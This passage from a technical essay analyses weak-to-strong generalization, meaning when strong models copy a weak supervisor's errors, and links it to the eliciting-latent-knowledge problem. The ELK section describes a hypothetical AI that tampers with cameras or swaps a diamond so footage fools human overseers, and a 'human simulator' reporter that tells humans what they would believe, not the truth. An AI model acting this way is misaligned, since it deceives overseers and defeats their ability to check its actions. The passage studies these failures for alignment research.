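However, the sentence made the answer prominent as well as decodable, because it stated the answer in plain words right before the student had to respond. A future model supervised by people would have to work out from the question alone what a person would say. The experiment tested only effortless copying, so it doesn't show how much harder copying must become before students stop doing it.

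### How much ordinary students copied

Burns and colleagues did not design their main experiments to make the supervisor easy to copy. They fine-tuned models from the GPT-4 family, whose pretraining compute spanned seven orders of magnitude, on 22 yes-or-no language tasks, chess puzzles, and predicting which of two chatbot replies people prefer. On the language tasks, plain training on weak labels recovered more than 20% of the performance gap even with very weak supervisors, and often more than 50% for the largest students. On the preference task, it usually recovered only about 10%.

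The students did copy their supervisors, though. When a student was much stronger than its supervisor, the student's accuracy on true test labels often rose and then fell, well before it had seen every training example once. Ordinary overfitting, in which a model memorizes particular examples, can't explain such an early fall, so the student must have been learning a rule that predicted the supervisor's errors on examples it had not yet seen.

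Stopping training at the best moment would therefore have raised PGR, by about 5 percentage points on the preference task and 15 on the language tasks. Burns and colleagues estimated this by using true labels to find the best moment, which a real developer could not do. Stopping according to held-out *weak* labels gave only about a third of the improvement on the language tasks. This makes sense because a student that is learning the supervisor's errors keeps getting better at predicting held-out weak labels.

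Agreement with the supervisor is a second measure of copying. A student that was always right would agree with its supervisor exactly as often as the supervisor was right. If the supervisor is right 70% of the time and the student agrees with it 80% of the time, both are wrong on at least 10% of questions, which is a third of the supervisor's mistakes. Burns and colleagues found that agreement was higher than the supervisor's accuracy, often noticeably, for all three kinds of task and all model sizes. The confidence loss reduced agreement, mainly on questions that the supervisor got wrong. In a few settings, the student fit the truth better than it fit the labels it was trained on.

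Some questions are hard for both models, so even a student trained on true labels would share some of its supervisor's errors, especially if the two were of similar size. Measuring copying by agreement alone therefore overstates it.

A student that copied some of its supervisor's errors could still encode the truth. On a subset of the language tasks, linear heads fitted to true labels averaged 72% accuracy on the features of the original pretrained model. After Burns and colleagues fine-tuned the model on weak labels, the same kind of head reached 78%, so training on flawed labels had made the truth more linearly decodable. The weakly trained model's own answers were noticeably less accurate than the head, so they didn't fully reflect what its features encoded. Full fine-tuning on true labels gave 82%.

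### Did larger students copy less?

Burns and colleagues were surprised to find that larger students agreed with a given supervisor less than smaller students did, especially on questions the supervisor got wrong. The larger students had more capacity to fit the supervisor's labels, and the training objective rewarded them for doing so. Burns and colleagues suggest that pretrained models have difficulty fitting the errors of smaller pretrained models, at least with limited fine-tuning data.

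This is encouraging, but I think it is weaker evidence about copying than it looks at first.

On a yes-or-no task, a student that disagrees with a wrong supervisor is right, so saying that larger students copy fewer errors is the same as saying that they are more accurate where the supervisor is wrong. A larger student could score better on this measure only because it makes fewer mistakes of its own.

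In the chess experiments, students that agreed less with their supervisors did not necessarily make better use of what they knew. Agreement again fell as students grew, but so did PGR for a given supervisor. Some strong students trained by much weaker supervisors chose worse moves than the same model did without fine-tuning. Burns and colleagues also tried adding random noise to the weak labels. The students then simulated the labels less well, especially early in training, but ended up no more accurate.

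Burns and colleagues also give a reason why the trend might reverse when people supervise superhuman models, which they call "imitation saliency". Their strong models had learned to predict human text, which did not specifically require predicting a small language model's mistakes. A future model trained on similar data will probably be very good at predicting what people think and say, including their mistakes. The supervisor's answers would then be readily available inside the model, much as they were in the SciQ and prompt experiments.

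The truth may also have been unusually easy to bring out in the 2023 experiments, because pretraining data contains many human-level answers to tasks like these. Superhuman knowledge may never appear in the data so directly. So the truth was probably prominent in those experiments and the supervisor's errors obscure, but the reverse could be true for a superhuman model.

### Later measurements

Later experiments support the finding that students copy some of their supervisor's errors but still usually outperform it. They provide much less evidence about the size trend, because the most comparable ones used students of roughly the same size.

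EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, repeated the basic experiment with open models, using Qwen1.5 0.5B to supervise Llama 3 8B. PGR was positive on all 21 datasets that left room for improvement. Linear heads trained with the weak labels on Llama's frozen middle-layer features did worse than fine-tuning, and did poorly on many datasets. The good results of linear heads in the 2023 paper therefore don't extend to every pair of models.

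Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, come closest to separating copied mistakes from shared ones. They paired four supervisors of 1 to 3 billion parameters with three students of 7 to 9 billion, on 15 of the language tasks that Burns and colleagues had used. They also trained a separate copy of each student on true labels. On test questions that this copy got right and the supervisor got wrong, the student trained on the supervisor's labels was right 71.9% of the time. It gave the supervisor's wrong answer on the other 28.1%, although the same pretrained model could have learned to give the right one.

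That 28% is probably the best single estimate of error copying between language models of this size. It includes some errors that are not copies, because two training runs of one model never agree perfectly. But Goel and colleagues trained with the confidence loss, and with plain training the student would probably have copied more. Following the supervisor also had benefits. The weakly trained student was right 42.2% of the time where the supervisor was right and the model trained on true labels was wrong.

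They then asked whether similarity between the two models predicts the gain. Their measure compares how often the models agree, $c_{\text{obs}}$, with how often they would agree by chance given their accuracies, $c_{\text{exp}}$:

$$\kappa = \frac{c_{\text{obs}} - c_{\text{exp}}}{1 - c_{\text{exp}}}.$$

For example, two models that are each right on 90% of yes-or-no questions would agree on $0.81 + 0.01 = 82\%$ of them by chance. If they actually agree on 91%, $\kappa$ is $0.09/0.18 = 0.5$. (The full version uses the models' probabilities instead of their final answers.)

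Students gained less when they had been more similar to their supervisor before training, with a correlation of −0.85. Much of this correlation reflects the difference in accuracy between the two models, and it weakens to −0.35 after controlling for that difference. Goel and colleagues don't claim that similarity causes the smaller gain. Similarity also doesn't measure how easily a student can copy its supervisor. A model that rarely makes human mistakes could have a low similarity score ($\kappa$) with a human supervisor and still be able to predict all of that supervisor's answers.

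The same paper also compared the mistakes of 130 language models. Among models of about the same accuracy from different developers, the more capable ones made more similar mistakes. If this trend extends to pairs of unequal models, weak-to-strong gains could shrink as both models improve, but the comparison did not include such pairs.

Several studies attribute the remaining gap to copied errors. *How to Mitigate Overfitting in Weak-to-strong Generalization?* (2025) finds significant overfitting to wrong labels in three series of language models on two mathematics benchmarks. In *Trust Functions* (2026), students trained only on weak labels that passed a trustworthiness filter were nearly as accurate as students trained on true labels in world knowledge, mathematics and chess puzzles. The labels that the filter removed were therefore probably the ones that hold students back.

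For one pair of models, by contrast, the supervisor's mistakes were probably harder to decode than its correct answers. AI agents found a method for Wen and colleagues that keeps the half of the training examples whose weak labels best fit the strong model's frozen representation. The score for fit depends partly on whether a linear head can predict the weak label from that representation. If the mistakes had been as easy to decode as the correct answers, the method would have kept them too. It reached a PGR of 0.75, compared with about 0.2 for most baselines, although other parts of the score may have contributed.

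### Planting a known error

The most direct measurement of copying comes from ordinary distillation, in which the teacher is the larger model. In *ErrOPD*, Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026) planted an error of known frequency in the teacher and checked whether the student learned it. The models had to score eight items and list the scores. The researchers trained teachers to end the list after the seventh item about a fifth of the time, which their students almost never did.

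The students wrote their own lists, and training pushed them towards the teacher's probabilities at each step. With forward KL, which amounts to ordinary cross-entropy training on the teacher's choices, the students' error rate rose by 13 to 23 percentage points within 42 training steps in four families of models. That increase is close to the teachers' own error rate of 19 to 22%. With reverse KL, which swaps the two sets of probabilities, the students' error rate rose by less than 0.05 points.

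The difference comes from how strongly each objective pushes on a rare choice. Let $q$ be the teacher's probability of making the error and $p$ the student's. In a simplified account, the student's log-odds of making the error change at rates proportional to

$$q - p \;\;\text{(forward)} \qquad\text{and}\qquad p(1-p)\left(\ln\frac{q}{1-q} - \ln\frac{p}{1-p}\right) \;\;\text{(reverse)}.$$

With $q = 0.2$ and $p = 0.0007$, the forward-KL push is nearly 50 times as large as the reverse-KL push. To test whether this difference mattered, Li and colleagues increased the reverse-KL push to the forward-KL size at the one decision where the error occurs, and the students then learned the error. However, the formula did not predict the timing well.

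Both rates reach zero only when $p = q$, so reverse KL can delay copying but not prevent it. When Li and colleagues trained for 210 steps, one student model acquired the error at the teacher's rate in three of eight runs. Students that already made the error in about one sample in a thousand acquired it within the original 42 steps. Weak-to-strong training normally uses forward KL, and a student would copy a simple, regular error like this one fastest.

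These planted errors are still artificial, and the supervisors in nearly all the experiments above are models or rules. There is less evidence about human errors. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work in which fine-tuning on erroneous human labels made language models less accurate, and in which models imitated mistakes that a person would make. Burns and colleagues were worried about models copying human errors, but they did not test this when they found that larger students copy less.

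## Can the truth win if it is encoded more strongly or the labels are few?

The proof of exact copying assumes a label for every input and no limit on the size of the weights. Real training usually penalizes large weights, stops early or has few labels. All three make weakly expressed features harder to use, so the outcome of training starts to depend on salience, which is how strongly the representation expresses each answer.

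### A penalty on large weights

Take the earlier yes-or-no questions, on which the supervisor is right 90% of the time, so that the correlation between $f$ and $g$ is $r = \mathbb{E}[fg] = 0.8$. Now let the representation express the truth at size $a$ and the supervisor's answer at size $b$, so that $h = (af, bg)$. Ridge regression is least squares with a penalty $k$ on the squared weights. Here it minimizes

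$$\mathbb{E}\big[(w_1 a f + w_2 b g - g)^2\big] + k\,(w_1^2 + w_2^2).$$

Setting the two derivatives to zero gives

$$(a^2 + k)\,w_1 + abr\,w_2 = ar, \qquad abr\,w_1 + (b^2 + k)\,w_2 = b.$$

Solving for the weights and multiplying each by its feature gives the student's output:

$$\frac{k a^2 r \cdot f \;+\; b^2\big(a^2(1 - r^2) + k\big) \cdot g}{(a^2 + k)(b^2 + k) - a^2 b^2 r^2}.$$

With $k = 0$, the first term vanishes and the output is exactly $g$. With a positive $k$, the student uses both features, and the larger term decides the questions on which $f$ and $g$ disagree. The truth wins those questions only if

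$$a^2 r > b^2 \qquad\text{and}\qquad k > \frac{a^2 b^2 (1 - r^2)}{a^2 r - b^2}.$$

If $a = 3$ and $b = 1$, the threshold is $3.24/6.2 \approx 0.52$.

| Penalty $k$ | Coefficient of $f$ | Coefficient of $g$ | Student's accuracy | Squared error against the truth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 90% | 0.40 |
| 0.5 | 0.42 | 0.44 | 90% | 0.12 |
| 0.6 | 0.45 | 0.40 | 100% | 0.11 |
| 1 | 0.51 | 0.30 | 100% | 0.10 |
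| 10 | 0.35 | 0.07 | 100% | 0.35 |

The truth can win even though $g$ predicts the labels perfectly, because a small weight on a large feature predicts most of them with a smaller penalty. If $a = b$, the truth loses at every penalty strength. The truth can win only if the size ratio $a/b$ exceeds $1/\sqrt{r}$, which is 1.12 here and 2.24 for a supervisor who is right only 60% of the time ($r = 0.2$).

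The truth's advantage also depends on how one sets the penalty. A common choice is to add a fixed penalty $\lambda$ to the *total* squared error on $n$ labels, which makes $k = \lambda/n$. If $\lambda = 100$, the truth wins with up to about 190 labels and loses with more.

Weak labels don't help a developer choose $k$, because the student's error on fresh weak labels is smallest at $k = 0$. Tuning the penalty on them will therefore produce a student that copies the supervisor.

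### Stopping early

Gradient descent has a similar effect without a penalty. Starting from zero, the weights first move in proportion to $(ar, b)$, so the coefficients of $f$ and $g$ grow in the ratio $a^2 r$ to $b^2$. The truth $f$ has the larger coefficient at first if $a^2 r > b^2$, the same condition as before. With further training, the weights approach $(0, 1/b)$, which gives the supervisor's answers.

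Suppose again that $a = 3$, $b = 1$ and $r = 0.8$. The student trains on half the squared error with very small steps, and time is the number of steps times the step size. At time 0.4, the output is about $0.66f + 0.19g$. At about time 1.6, the supervisor's coefficient overtakes the truth's and the student's accuracy drops from 100% to 90%. By time 5, the output is $0.14f + 0.83g$. Burns and colleagues saw the same rise and fall in their language models.

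Gradient descent generally learns the highest-variance combinations of features first. After time $t$, a share $e^{-vt}$ of a combination with variance $v$ remains unlearned, while ridge regression with penalty $k$ leaves out a share $k/(v + k)$. Stopping at time $t$ is therefore roughly like using a penalty of $1/t$. Training for longer would remove the advantage of stronger encoding, but adding labels would not, because this calculation assumes unlimited labels.

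### Salience is an assumption

Neither calculation gives a reason to expect $a^2 r > b^2$. Pretraining makes features large if they vary a lot or help with the pretraining objective, and a feature can do both without being the true answer to the task. The "imitation saliency" that worried Burns and colleagues would correspond to a large $b$. Researchers have also built datasets in which the truth is not the most salient feature.

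Finding that the truth is linearly decodable doesn't settle the matter either. An unpenalized head trained on true labels can read the truth from a feature of any size, so its accuracy says little about $a$. Salience also depends on preprocessing. If a developer rescales every feature to have the same variance, as is common before fitting a linear head, then $a = b$ in the two-feature example and the supervisor wins. (In a real network, where many features share an answer, rescaling each one wouldn't necessarily make the two answers equally salient.)

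### Few labels and many features

With very few labels, the outcome depends as much on chance as on salience. Suppose $h = (3f, g)$ and the student has one label, which it fits with the smallest possible weights. If the supervisor got that question right, the student's output is $0.9f + 0.1g$, which is correct on every question. If the supervisor got it wrong, the output is $-0.9f + 0.1g$, which is wrong on every question. Once the labels include one right answer and one wrong answer, they determine both weights, and the student copies the supervisor.

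A representation can delay this if it also has a large number $d$ of faint, independent features, each with variance 1. The student can then use them to memorize the labels that its main features fit badly. If the number of labels $m$ is much smaller than $d$, the faint features affect the main ones almost exactly as a penalty of $k = d/m$ would. For example, with 10,000 faint features and main features of size $a = 30$ and $b = 10$, the truth wins with up to about 190 labels.

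Wu and Sahai (2025) prove a much stronger result of this kind in *Provable Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Benign Overfitting*. Their student can represent the supervisor exactly and fits every weak label, including the wrong ones. In one regime, the student is right on almost every new question, even though the supervisor does hardly better than a coin toss. In another regime, the student does no better than the supervisor.

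In their model, the supervisor learns from $n$ clean labels, and every other quantity is a power of $n$. The inputs are Gaussian, and the student's representation has $n^p$ independent features, where $p > 1$. Of these, $n^\rho$ are "favoured", with variance about $n^{p-c}$, where $\rho < 1$ and $\rho < c < p$. The rest are faint, with variance about 1. (Wu and Sahai write $r$ for $\rho$ and $q + r$ for $c$.) A smaller $c$ gives the favoured features more variance. The true answer is the sign of one favoured feature.

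The supervisor sees a subset of the student's features, including the one that holds the truth. The same features are favoured for both models, but the strength of the favouring can differ. Write $p_w$ and $c_w$ for the supervisor's values of $p$ and $c$. Training then has three steps:

1. The supervisor fits its $n$ clean labels exactly, using the smallest possible weights.
2. It gives yes-or-no labels to $m = n^u$ new inputs, where $u > 1$.
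3. The student fits all $m$ labels exactly, also with the smallest possible weights.

The theorem requires $c > u$, $c_w > 1$ and an upper limit on the number of weak labels, $u < (p + 1 + c - c_w)/2$. As $n$ grows, the student's error rate then tends to

$$0 \;\text{ if }\; u > c_w - \min\{1 - \rho,\; p + 1 - 2c\}, \qquad \tfrac12 \;\text{ if }\; u < c_w - \min\{1 - \rho,\; p + 1 - 2c\}.$$

The supervisor's own error rate tends to ½ if $p_w + 1 < 2c_w$.

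For example, let $p = 2$, $\rho = 0.5$, $c = 1.3$, $p_w = 1.7$ and $c_w = 1.6$. As $n$ grows, the supervisor approaches random guessing, and the student's error rate drops from ½ to 0 when $u$ passes 1.2. The upper limit for success is $u < 1.35$, but the theorem also requires $u < c$, so it only covers $u$ up to 1.3. The condition $u < c$ is always the stricter one when success is possible, because success requires $p + 1 > c + c_w$, which puts the upper limit above $c$. With $n = 1{,}000$, the student has a million features, about 32 of them favoured, and the theorem's range for success is about 4,000 to 8,000 weak labels. These figures only give a sense of scale, because the theorem is about the limit of large $n$.

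The student succeeds because it encodes the truth more strongly than other features and because the supervisor's mistakes are spread over a huge number of faint features. The supervisor puts only a little weight on the true feature, so each weak label carries almost no information about the truth, but all the labels are slightly biased towards it. The student learns this shared bias through its strongly encoded true feature. It also memorizes the supervisor's mistakes, but it does so through its own faint features, which have little effect on new inputs.

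Both the favouring and the scattering are necessary. If the student's features have the same exponents as the supervisor's, the theorem gives no gain, so a model cannot improve by training on its own labels. Wu and Sahai also expect a third regime, imitation, if the supervisor relies on a direction that is faint in its own features but moderately favoured in the student's. With enough labels, the student would then learn to copy the supervisor, even if it still had more features than labels. This regime is the concern if a strong model has learned to predict its supervisor.

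The sharp jump from chance to perfect accuracy also requires the truth to align with a single favoured feature. Wu and Sahai note that it rarely does in practice, and that accuracy would then jump between two intermediate values. In their simulations with $n = 50$, accuracy rose gradually as weak labels were added.

No amount of further training removes the gain, because the student already fits its labels completely. But Wu and Sahai expect a student trained by gradient descent to lose the gain and imitate its weak supervisor once the labels far outnumber the student's features, which in the example means well over a million labels. The theorem doesn't cover label counts between 8,000 and a million.

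### Too few labels to reproduce the supervisor

Zeinalpour and Najafi show that a shortage of labels can produce a gain even if the student's features give it no advantage. When there are fewer labels ($m$) than features ($d$), the student keeps only the part of the supervisor's weight vector that lies in a random $m$-dimensional subspace. On average, it keeps a share of every direction, with larger shares for directions with higher variance, and the shares add up to $m$.

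If all directions have the same variance, the student keeps the same share $m/d$ of the truth and of the error, so it gains nothing. The student can gain only if the supervisor's error lies more in the faint directions than the truth does. Zeinalpour and Najafi work out when the student gains if the $i$-th direction has variance $i^{-\alpha}$ and the supervisor's own training labels were noisy. For $\alpha$ between 1 and 2, the student gains with any label count that is a fixed share of $d$ below 100%. For $\alpha$ between 2 and about 2.41, the share must exceed a critical value. Very few labels can make the student worse than its supervisor, as happens with one label if $\alpha$ is below 2 and the noise is low enough.

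The gain persists with unlimited training but disappears once $m$ reaches $d$. Zeinalpour and Najafi cite large distillation experiments by Busbridge and colleagues, in which adding teacher-labelled examples eventually removed the student's advantage, even though a large capacity gap remained.

In their second model, the student has its own random features, and the number of features can be the bottleneck instead. If the student has too few to represent the supervisor, more labels only reduce noise and no longer lead the student to copy the supervisor. This gain survives unlimited labels and training, but only because the supervisor's answer is no longer linearly decodable, so the original construction no longer applies.

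### Unlimited labels but limited training

*Weak-to-Strong Generalization Even in Random Feature Networks, Provably* (Medvedev, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) studies the opposite case, where labels are unlimited and the whole gain comes from early stopping. A random feature network has a first layer of random, frozen neurons, and training adjusts only the linear head on top. The supervisor and the student differ only in width, the number of neurons. The paper shows that a wide student can beat a narrow supervisor if training stops in time, but loses its gain if training continues.

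Oliveira and Paquette (2026), in *Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory*, calculate what happens at every stopping time for an infinitely wide student. Split the supervisor's answer into independent patterns $e_i(x)$ with coefficients $g_i$, and let $\psi_i$ be the strength of each pattern in the student's representation. The student's output after time $t$ is

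$$\sum_i \big(1 - e^{-\psi_i t}\big)\, g_i\, e_i(x).$$

Each pattern grows towards the supervisor's version of it, and the strong patterns do so first. As $t$ goes to infinity, the sum becomes the supervisor's answer and the gain falls to zero. At intermediate $t$, the student can have learned the patterns that make up the truth but not those that contain most of the supervisor's error.

In one of their cases, the inputs have $D$ dimensions, the truth is a quadratic pattern and the supervisor has $D^3$ neurons. Its squared error is then of order $1/D$. A student that stops after a time of order $D^3 \log D$ has an error of order $1/D^2$. If it continues to a time of order $D^5 \log D$, it has learned the supervisor's errors too, and its error is back to order $1/D$. (For the ReLU networks in this case, the result rests on an approximation that closely matched simulations.)

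If the true answer has an average square of 1, no stopping time can bring the student's error below the square of the supervisor's error, so a supervisor with an error of 0.1 can't produce a student with an error below 0.01. The possible gain shrinks further if the truth combines patterns that the student learns at different speeds, because the best time to stop for one pattern may be too early or too late for another. If the supervisor's network is too narrow to learn part of the truth, the student can't recover that part from the supervisor's labels.

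These supervisors make errors because they have too few random neurons, so their errors are mainly in patterns that the student learns late. If a supervisor's errors followed a prominent pattern, the student would not have this early period of training before it learns them.

*From Linear to Nonlinear* (Oh, Song and Yun, 2025) reports a similar window in networks whose features change during training. Each artificial image contains two signals, each easy or hard, and some noise. The supervisor, a linear network, can learn only the easy signals, so it guesses on images with two hard ones. It labels images with one of each correctly because of the easy signal, and the student can learn the hard signal from these images.

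Oh and colleagues prove that, with plenty of labels, the student at some point early in training agrees with every correct label in its training set and disagrees with every wrong one. They did not prove what happens later, but in simulations accuracy often fell to the supervisor's level or below. With fewer labels, the student can train to completion and still be more accurate than the supervisor, as long as the labels aren't too scarce. In simulations with a supervisor that was right 85% of the time, a student with 75 labels ended up about as accurate as the supervisor, and a student with 2,000 labels ended up more accurate. With 20,000 labels, the student became nearly perfect and then got worse.

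They also tested modified images of handwritten digits, some of them very dim. The average gain was −1.4 percentage points with 500 labels, 2.4 with 1,000 and 0.7 with 2,500. This fits the theory, but accuracy varied by one to four points between the five runs, so the decline from 1,000 to 2,500 labels is not firmly established.

### Penalties that stay in place

A penalty, unlike early stopping or scarce labels, can keep its effect when both labels and training are unlimited, provided that developers don't shrink it as labels are added. In *On the Mechanisms of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Moniri and Hassani (2025) work out when a penalty helps, assuming that both models use ridge regression and all features are equally salient. The best penalty for the supervisor is $\sigma^2 d / n$, where $\sigma^2$ is the noise in its $n$ training labels and $d$ is the number of features. If the supervisor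 used this penalty or a larger one, the student can't beat the supervisor. If the supervisor's penalty was too small, the student's own penalty can compensate. A student with more labels than features improves with any sufficiently small penalty. For a student with fewer labels, the range of penalties that help is more limited, and sometimes no penalty helps.

This kind of gain is of little use for yes-or-no questions. With unlimited labels and equally salient features, the student's weights are the supervisor's weights divided by $1 + k$. The student's squared error can be lower than the supervisor's because its answers are less extreme, but every answer has the same sign as the supervisor's, so the student makes the same mistakes.

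Encoding the truth more strongly can help the student beat its supervisor. Moniri and Hassani also give the student a much lighter penalty along one direction, which has correlation $\zeta$ with the truth direction. This is equivalent to a representation in which pretraining has enlarged that direction. The lighter penalty lowers the student's error by an amount proportional to $\zeta^2$, and the student can then beat even a supervisor with the best possible penalty. With 500 features and 2,000 labels for each model, a student with a small $\zeta$ never beat such a supervisor, but students with a larger $\zeta$ did at some penalties. As the student's penalty goes to zero, this advantage also disappears, and a student with more labels than features becomes a copy of its supervisor.

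Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Improved Scaling Laws via Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Ridge Regression*, show that with ridge regression, the student's error can in some settings fall with the amount of data at the best possible rate, even though the supervisor's error does not fall at all. More data therefore does not have to end the student's gain over its supervisor. But the right ridge penalty depends on the truth, so developers would have to choose it without being able to trust the weak labels.

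### A pretrained starting point

The calculations for frozen features start the head at zero. If the whole network can change, pretraining also gives the student a starting point, which might already be close to the truth. Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, analyse a model in which the answer is a nonlinear function of one direction in the input. The function is hard enough that a student starting from random weights learns almost nothing, even from true labels. They represent pretraining as finding the direction in which the inputs vary most. They assume this direction is already well aligned with the truth, which is again an assumption about salience.

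They prove that such a student stays in a region around the truth direction. Their upper bound on its average squared distance from the truth falls during training, but only to a floor of

$$\frac{7\delta G}{\mu} + \frac{2\phi^2}{\mu^2},$$

where $\delta$ sets the step size, $G$ the noise in the updates, $\mu$ how strongly training pulls towards the truth, and $\phi$ how far the supervisor's bias can distort that pull.

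The gradient from the weak labels is zero at the supervisor's own direction, because that direction fits the labels perfectly. By the inequality behind the theorem, if the supervisor is inside the region, its squared distance from the truth is at most $\phi^2/\mu^2$, which is less than the student's floor. The theorem can therefore guarantee a gain over the supervisor only if the supervisor is outside the region, in which case the student was already closer to the truth before it saw any weak labels.

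The theorem covers a number of training steps proportional to the input dimension, with a fresh label at each step, so it doesn't show that the gain lasts indefinitely. In Yao and colleagues' simulations, well-pretrained students quickly beat the supervisor, then slowly drifted back towards its level of error. Moniri and Hassani prove a similar result for a student that has already learned a hard, general skill and needs an easy, task-specific one from its supervisor. One training step on the supervisor's labels can add the easy skill without erasing the hard one, but they warn that too much training can make the student forget the hard one.

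Yao and colleagues also measured the effect of pretraining in language models, using linear heads on frozen features. They trained a head on each of 154 pretraining checkpoints from Pythia-6.9B and 317 from OLMo-7B, using a smaller model's labels for which of two chatbot replies is more helpful or harmless. The heads did worse than the supervisor on the earliest checkpoints but better on later ones. The more accurately a linear head could decode the truth from a checkpoint, the better the weakly trained head did. For Pythia on the harmlessness data, this decoding accuracy accounted for about 90% of the variation in the weakly trained heads' performance ($R^2 \approx 0.90$). It also predicted their success better than pretraining loss did.

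This is good evidence that a decodable truth helps in practice, at least when training is as short as it was here, with each head making only one pass over its labels. But Yao and colleagues did not measure how well the same features encoded the supervisor's answers, so the result doesn't show whether a head would learn the truth or the supervisor's answers if a model encoded both strongly.

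## How does this relate to the human simulator in eliciting latent knowledge?

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report for the Alignment Research Center (ARC), described a similar choice between truth and imitation two years before the first weak-to-strong experiments. It introduced the terms "human simulator" and "direct translator".

### The SmartVault and its two reporters

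The report's main example is the SmartVault, a building that protects a diamond. An AI system operates its defences, which are too complicated for the owners to follow. The system relies on a predictor, a network that takes the camera footage so far and a proposed sequence of actions and outputs what the camera will show next. The system searches for actions whose predicted footage looks good to a human. Some of those actions keep the diamond safe, but others swap it for a fake or tamper with the camera and produce footage that looks just as good.

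If the predictor correctly forecasts what a hacked camera will show, its internal state must reflect the hacking. Eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) is the problem of training a model to report such facts. Christiano and colleagues add a second head to the predictor, called the reporter, which reads the predictor's internal state and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" They train the reporter on scenarios that humans fully understand, such as ones where a weak AI runs the vault and any tampering is obvious. They hope it will also answer correctly about tampering that no human could notice.

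To show how this could fail, they suppose that the predictor and the human both reason with Bayes nets. A Bayes net is a set of variables joined by arrows, where each variable's probabilities depend on the variables that point to it. The predictor's net might have one variable for every point in space, recording what is there, while the human's net has a single variable for the diamond's location. The direct translator computes the human's variables from the predictor's. It goes through the points, finds the diamond and reports its location.

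The human simulator takes only the footage and the actions from the predictor, then works out what a human who saw them would conclude. An earlier post, *Answering questions honestly given world model mismatches*, gives a formula for an idealized human's answer to a question $q$ after seeing observations $\omega$:

$$\text{HumanAnswer}(q, \omega) = \text{Answer}\big(q,\; P(s \mid O(s) = \omega)\big).$$

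Here $s$ is a possible state of the world in the human's model, and $O(s)$ is what the human would observe in that state. If a theft and a quiet night produce the same footage, the formula gives the same answer for both.

### Two arguments

The report gives two reasons to expect the human simulator, and they need different assumptions. First, human labels contain mistakes. The human simulator reproduces them, so it fits the labels better than the direct translator, which doesn't.

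The second argument assumes that humans answer every training question correctly. Both reporters then fit the training set perfectly, so the data doesn't favour either. They give different answers only after training, on questions that humans would get wrong.

Christiano and colleagues concentrate on the second argument and discuss errors in an appendix. They think there are promising ways to remove or tolerate errors, and that a training method that favours the direct translator on perfect data would also tolerate a few wrong labels. They say Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had described nearly the same problem earlier, was more concerned about the errors.

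Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, turn both arguments into theorems. They call a trained system robustly capable if it behaves optimally, by the standard it was trained on, under every change to its environment. If the evaluator makes learnable mistakes during training, every robustly capable system simulates the evaluator. If the evaluator makes no mistakes in training but would make some elsewhere, a training method that is indifferent between robustly capable systems may still produce the simulator. The second theorem doesn't establish how likely this is, and it doesn't cover methods that favour one kind of system over another, such as those with a suitable regularizer (a penalty added to the training objective).

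### What the linear construction reproduces

The linear construction is a small, exact version of the first argument. The representation $h(x)$ corresponds to the predictor's internal state, the linear head to the reporter, the truth direction to the direct translator, and the supervisor-simulating direction to the human simulator. "Learnable mistakes" means that $g$ is linearly decodable, in which case the population fit copies $g$, as proved earlier. A head that predicts the truth because of a penalty or early stopping doesn't contradict Friedl and colleagues' first theorem. It fits the weak labels less well than it could, so it isn't optimal by their standard.

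The second argument also requires the training questions to differ from the later ones. On the training questions, the supervisor's error $e(x)$ must be zero. The error is linear in $h(x)$, and a linear function that is zero on enough varied inputs is zero everywhere. So if the supervisor errs on later questions, the representations of the training questions must all lie in a smaller subspace where the error is zero. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) makes the converse point in a related linear model. If the cases that a human understands vary enough in feature space, correct labels on them determine the correct labels for the rest.

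Take the yes-or-no example again, with $h = (af, bg)$, and suppose that the supervisor is right about every training question. Then every training input is either $(a, b)$ or $(-a, -b)$, and infinitely many heads fit the labels. The one with the smallest weights, which gradient descent also reaches from zero, outputs

$$\frac{a^2 f + b^2 g}{a^2 + b^2}.$$

On later questions where $f$ and $g$ disagree, the head is right if $a > b$ and wrong if $a < b$, and more labels of the same kind never change this. So when the labels contain no learnable mistakes, salience permanently determines which answer the head gives. In the other argument, where the labels do contain learnable mistakes, greater salience for the truth only delays copying.

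The result also depends on how the representation stores the supervisor's answer. Suppose the fruit supervisor labels only the three emptier kinds of crate, and the representation has the extra feature that marks full crates. That feature is always zero in training, so the head with the smallest weights ignores it, however large it is, and correctly gives 10 kg for a full crate. Both $f$ and $g$ are again linearly decodable, but here the supervisor's error has its own feature, so the head learns the truth even if the truth isn't more salient.

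### How many wrong labels are too many?

Christiano and colleagues expected some margin of error, and the two-feature example lets us calculate one. With $a = 3$ and $b = 1$, the truth won only with a ridge penalty of at least 0.52 when one label in ten was wrong. By the same formula, a penalty of about 0.0045 is enough when one label in a thousand is wrong. For rare errors, the threshold is roughly 4.5 times the error rate.

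If the penalty on the total squared error is fixed at 100, training therefore favours the truth up to about 22 learnable mistakes, no matter how many correct labels come with them. This agrees with Christiano's warning in an earlier post, *Teaching ML to answer questions honestly instead of predicting human answers*, that if developers keep collecting labels and sometimes make mistakes, training ends in imitation no matter how strongly it initially favours honesty. If $a < b$, there is no margin for mistakes.

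The report gives a similar illustration. If 10,000 labels are enough to train an honest reporter, an error rate well below 1 in 10,000 is tolerable, but if training takes a billion labels, the rate must be nearer 1 in a billion. To reduce errors, Christiano and colleagues suggest counting an answer as wrong only when a human is confident that another answer is better, and having an AI critic point out how the human might be mistaken. They also suggest rechecking or discarding labels that have an unusually large influence on the reporter. In the two-feature example, checking influential labels works well when mistakes are rare, because only the mislabelled questions lie off the line through $(a, b)$ and $(-a, -b)$, but it is less promising when the supervisor is wrong a tenth of the time.

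### Where the two problems differ

| | Linear construction | ELK report |
|---|---|---|
| The human's answer | Already in the representation | The reporter may have to compute it |
| Reporter | One weighted sum of frozen features | Any network that training can find |
| Later questions | Same distribution as the labels | Harder, including undetectable tampering |
| Standard | Average error | No clear failure in any plausible case |

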